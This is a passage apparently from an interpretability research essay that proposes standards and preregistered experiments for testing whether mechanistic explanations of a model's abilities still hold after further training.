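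Barez and colleagues propose five standards for judging mechanistic explanations: whether the importance scores match the real effects of components, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it holds across seeds and snapshots, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether people can use the explanation. They also point out that nearly all evidence for internal warning signs comes from analysis done after training. A harder test would therefore require researchers to fix their predictions in advance.

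To test whether the case carries over, researchers could choose several abilities for their importance, without first checking which are easy to interpret. They would publish an explanation of how the current model handles each one and state how much of the behaviour it covers. After further training produced a large gain, they would apply the old explanations and tools unchanged, in several training runs, and report every failure. The best candidates would be abilities that depend heavily on MLPs or require many steps of reasoning.

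A smaller version of this experiment may need no new training, because Qwen2.5-7B is the starting point for both the diffusion model studied by Kong and colleagues and a reasoning model studied by Venhoff and colleagues. If the reasoning model is also much better at the arithmetic task, researchers could compare its important connections with those of the base model. Many shared connections would suggest that the switch to diffusion caused most of the reorganisation. If only a handful were shared, as with the diffusion model, a gain in ability could make a detailed map of a model obsolete even when the model still generates one token at a time.
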